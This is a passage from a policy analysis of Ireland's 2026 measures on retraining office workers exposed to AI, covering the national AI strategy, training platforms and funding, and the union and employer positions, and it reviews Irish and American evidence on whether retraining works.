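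The full *National Digital and AI Strategy 2030* lists 12 actions on skills. Those for 2026 included a roadmap for technology skills, a national publicity campaign, an online training platform and a National Skills Observatory. The list includes AI training for teachers and college staff, but nothing specifically for clerks or other office workers at high risk of replacement, and it gives no budgets.

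The observatory could do the most for exposed workers, although it will not train anyone. The government wants it to help find gaps in training, including for people whose jobs AI is likely to change. If it tracked which occupations were shrinking, the government could direct training places and grants to workers in those occupations.

The strategy also describes a much more targeted programme at the National College of Ireland. Over two cycles, it will give 200 unemployed or underemployed young people from Dublin's north inner city a year of classes, projects, mentoring and paid work placements. The aim is for at least three-quarters of them to move into a job, an apprenticeship or further study. People changing occupation may need this kind of intensive help, but the programme is for those aged 16 to 24.

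The government's target is for 75 per cent of enterprises to use AI by 2030, up from about 15 per cent in 2024. Higher productivity is a good reason to want this, but if the government gets anywhere near its target, AI will reach many exposed workers within a few years, and training will need to reach them just as quickly.

On 26 March, Lawless launched the year's Springboard+ courses, which lead to qualifications from certificates to master's degrees. Holohan (2026), in *Minister Lawless Launches Springboard+ 2026 Courses*, counted more than 7,200 places on 244 courses. The courses are free for unemployed people and those returning to work, while people with jobs usually pay a tenth of the fee for higher-level courses. Springboard+ is probably the best existing route for an office worker who wants a new occupation, because the courses are substantial and many are part-time. But even if every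 place went to someone in the Bank's exposed group of about 395,000 people, fewer than one in 50 of the group would get a place.

The online platform, AIReady.ie, opened on 23 April and is free to anyone. In *Minister Lawless Launches AIReady.ie to Upskill One Million People in AI*, the government set a target of one million people, equal to more than a third of the number in work. According to *Government launches national AI skills platform* (2026), from the Public Relations Institute of Ireland (PRII), the first four courses were for beginners and had two or three ten-minute modules each, so someone could finish all four in two hours.

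The courses were mainly for small business owners, farmers, people returning to work and older people, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Government launches new AI skilling platform*. These groups may well have needed an introduction to AI, but farmers are among the workers least exposed to it in the country. Two hours of lessons could help a secretary use a chatbot at work but would not qualify her for a different job.

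### What unions and employers agreed on

The National Economic and Social Council advises the government on long-term economic and social questions. Its members include the leaders of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions (ICTU) and two large unions, a representative of the employers' group Ibec, and the Department of Finance's most senior civil servant. The council's April report on AI is therefore a fair guide to what these groups could all accept.

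In *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), the Council wrote that education, retraining and social safety nets would have to adapt to AI. It wanted collective bargaining to support those changes, and the state to help direct workers to parts of the economy that are harder to automate. Like the ESRI, it warned that large-scale displacement could reduce revenue from the wage taxes that pay for social protection.

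The Council's priority actions were much less concrete about jobs. They included a national AI literacy strategy, better oversight of AI systems and early discussions with workers whom AI is likely to affect, but no retraining scheme and no new payment for people who lose their jobs. This is partly because the Council deliberately took a broad view of AI. Unions and employers may also find it easier to agree on the need for dialogue than on who should pay for retraining.

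The Council also cited IMF research that casts some doubt on whether retraining is the answer. Ireland's workforce ranks near the top for readiness to learn new skills, but firms may not demand enough of those skills. The researchers therefore recommended help for growing companies. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder, by contrast, found a shortage of highly skilled people in fields such as ICT and engineering. Both findings can be right, because an economy can be short of engineers while many other graduates work in jobs below their skill level. General courses would do little about either problem.

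Unions were more specific about where to act. At a 26 May labour market conference run by the Nevin Economic Research Institute, which the trade union movement supports, a speaker proposed AI charters for sectors where jobs are at high risk. The slides, from NERI (2026), also included a proposal for "observatories" in which government, employers and unions would follow AI's effects sector by sector. These proposals were closer to the March article's recommendation than most government measures were, because they started with the sectors at risk.

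### July and August: a full training fund

Employers pay a levy of about 1 per cent of most employees' wages into the National Training Fund, which had built up a large surplus. In July, Ibec demanded that the government spend more of it. Ibec's head of skills, Kara McGann, complained in *Ireland risks failing to capitalise on multi-billion euro AI opportunity* (2026) that the state was treating the fund like a rainy-day fund "in the middle of a monsoon".

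Ibec's new report, supported by the consultancy Accenture, found that 64 per cent of roles would need significant reskilling. That group is much broader than the workers AI might displace, since an engineer who keeps her job may also have to learn new tools. Ibec wanted a single national strategy that gave government, employers and colleges specific responsibilities. It also wanted far more adults in lifelong learning, although Ireland's participation rate, at 48.3 per cent, was already almost nine percentage points above the EU average.

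Employers had done little of the training themselves. According to the Council, only 44 per cent of firms in Ibec's own 2025 skills survey considered AI skills important. About 30 per cent of large firms provided AI training, compared with 13 per cent of smaller ones. Small firms often can't spare the staff or the money, which is a good argument for public funding, but the survey suggests a lack of state money was not the only obstacle.

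The government had already begun to release some of the surplus. Lawless (2026) told a teachers' union in the spring, in *Minister Lawless TUI Annual Congress 2026*, that the government had committed €1.485 billion from the fund over the six years to 2030. This is about €250 million a year, but only part of it will reach exposed workers. *Minister Lawless receives approval from Oireachtas for National Training Fund Amendment Bill* divides the package into €885 million for running costs, including general funding for higher education, and €600 million for capital projects such as facilities to train vets and healthcare staff.

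In August, The Irish Times' *Government hides behind ‘fiscal rules’ in holding back AI skills investment* (2026) put the unused money at €2 billion and called it a "war chest". The fiscal rules do constrain its use, because money that employers paid in years ago still counts as public spending in the year the state uses it. The Bank also wanted slower growth in public spending. The government could avoid the conflict by cutting other spending or by moving existing training money towards the workers most at risk.

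In *Minister Lawless warns Ireland at critical moment in AI skills race*, Lawless said he had repurposed €4 million for a scheme that subsidises fees for short courses. That would be about €10 for each of the 395,000 exposed workers.

The Expert Group on Future Skills Needs gave ministers better news in August. Its paper, *The Irish Labour Market and AI in 2026*, by Diarmaid Smyth, found that Ireland was generating AI jobs at two to three times the pace of other EU countries. The department for enterprise reported in *Ireland’s labour market emerges as a global front runner* that the country also ranked second in the EU for AI skills and for how widely the economy uses AI. Two years earlier, the share of Irish enterprises using AI had been barely above the EU average, so either adoption had grown very quickly or the ranking measures something else, such as use by individuals.

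The main risk in the department's summary is the uneven spread of AI. On that view, a small accountancy practice that doesn't use AI will fall behind larger competitors. The practice's bookkeeper, however, may be at risk once it does adopt AI. The minister for enterprise, Peter Burke, wanted to "double down" on education and training, while the junior minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, said that Ireland was already seeing the benefits of adoption. Neither minister specifically mentioned the occupations that might shrink.

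### The autumn debate

In its spring forecast, the Department of Finance expected unemployment to stay at 4.7 per cent in 2026 and rise only to 4.8 per cent in 2027, but it named AI as a possible source of both productivity gains and job losses, according to the Irish Examiner's *Government predicts €1.2bn budget deficit and says inflation could reach 6.7%* (2026). Around the time of the October budget, the Irish Times asked in a headline whether AI would "kill our rosy jobs growth forecasts". Ibec's budget submission had listed a new approach to talent as its first investment priority.

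Niamh Smyth also became franker about jobs. In *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026), an interview published by The Irish Times on 9 October, she called herself "cautiously optimistic" but accepted that some kinds of work would need fewer people. Five days later, Martin said that AI would not displace workers in the public service and announced a new forum on its effects in the workplace. He urged AI's critics to focus on the positives, as reported in The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026).

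If Martin's assurance holds, a clerk in a government office has much better protection than one in an insurance company. But public bodies, like technology companies, can shrink without dismissing anyone, so the assurance does little to help a graduate looking for a first job.

Kevin Callinan, general secretary of the public service union Fórsa, said his union did not oppose AI outright. He objected that the Health Service Executive, which runs the public health service, had consulted 30 organisations on its AI strategy but none that represented workers. The Irish Times published his remarks in *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026) on 12 October, two days before Martin announced the forum.

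ICTU's general secretary, Owen Reidy, argued that workers should have a central role as workplaces change. His organisation feared that "catastrophising" over job losses would undermine efforts to improve the quality of jobs, according to The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026). Most workers exposed to AI will probably keep their jobs for some time. If they believe that it will soon replace them whatever they do, they have less reason to bargain over workloads, monitoring or a share of the gains.

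Ibec's chief executive, Danny McCoy, also had doubts about replacing people with AI. In The Irish Times' *‘Mania’ for adopting AI to cut costs poses long-term risks* (2026), he asked firms whether they were merely swapping dependence on their employees for dependence on AI. A company that dismisses its clerks may find it hard to rehire them if its AI supplier raises prices, and much of the saving could go to the technology giants. McCoy's argument would be weaker if competition kept AI cheap, but it meant that employers and unions had more in common than usual.

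The government launched its Pathways to Work employment strategy in November, with some targeted support. The Irish Times' *Marginalised groups to get more job market supports* (2026) reported extra help for people at a disadvantage in the labour market and fewer barriers for businesses that want to hire. There is a strong case for helping disadvantaged groups first, but a bookkeeper with 20 years' experience is unlikely to belong to one until she has been out of work for a long time.

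### Does retraining work?

Irish evaluations of training for unemployed people give mixed results. *The Impact of Training Programme Type and Duration on the Employment Chances of the Unemployed in Ireland* (McGuinness, O'Connell and Kelly, 2014) compared claimants who took state-funded training with similar claimants who did not. Those who trained were less likely to be unemployed after two years, and the effect varied with the type and length of the course.

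Kelly, McGuinness and Walsh (2015) reached a much less encouraging result in *An Evaluation of the Back to Education Allowance*. Jobseekers who returned to full-time education in autumn 2008 were substantially less likely to be in work several years later than similar people who had not. Full-time students have less time to look for jobs, and some go on to further courses. These students also returned to a labour market in deep recession, so the allowance might do better in a stronger economy. The result is still a reason not to assume that a long course is better than a short one.

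Both studies compared people who chose to train with people who did not. Researchers can match the two groups by age, education and work history, but not by motivation, so motivation may explain some of the difference in outcomes. The evidence also concerns unemployed people in general rather than experienced office workers who have lost their jobs to technology.

American research comes closer to that case. In *Estimating the returns to community college schooling for displaced workers* (2005), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied people in Washington State who had lost long-held jobs in the early 1990s. A year of college courses raised their later earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. Technical, maths and science courses raised earnings by about 14 per cent for men and 29 per cent for women, while other courses had little or no effect.

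Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, better separated the effect of help from the motivation of the people who received it. Americans who lose their jobs to foreign competition can get retraining and longer unemployment payments if an official approves their case, and some officials are stricter than others. Workers whose cases happened to go to lenient officials earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period, and the study cannot fully separate the value of the training from that of the payments.

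A large American experiment had more disappointing results. Researchers randomly assigned jobseekers in 28 areas to different levels of help (Fortson and colleagues, 2017, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*). Access to training money did not raise earnings within 30 months, although many people without it found other ways to train. Personal help from employment advisers did raise earnings.

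The timing of evaluations may explain some of the disagreement. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) combined more than 200 evaluations from around the world in *What Works?* and found that employment programmes had almost no effect on average in the first year. The benefits were larger after two or three years, especially for programmes that taught skills. An evaluation that stops early can therefore understate the benefits of training.

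For a mid-career office worker, the cost of taking a year out to retrain matters as much as the benefit. Suppose a clerk who has lost her job could find another at €28,000 a year, or at 10 per cent more after a year's full-time course. She would gain €2,800 a year but give up €28,000 in wages while she studied. Ignoring tax, benefits and fees, she would need ten years to recover those wages. That might be worthwhile at 40, but at 58 she would reach the state pension age of 66 first.

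The calculation looks much better if she can study part-time before she loses her job, which is a good reason to offer exposed workers places early. It also depends on the course. Technical subjects had the best results in the American studies, but those results date from long before AI could write software, and some technical jobs are now at risk.

How people learn could matter too. The Council cited an experiment in Türkiye in which nearly a thousand secondary school students practised maths with or without AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but scored 17 per cent worse than the others in an exam without it. Adults may behave differently, but a clerk could earn a certificate without gaining many new skills if the course lets a chatbot do the exercises.

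None of this evidence suggests that a 20-minute online course will help anyone change occupation. A substantial part-time course linked to jobs that employers are trying to fill would help a 40-year-old clerk more, provided she had enough income to finish it if she lost her job halfway through. An adviser who knows which local employers would value her experience might help a 58-year-old clerk more than any course.
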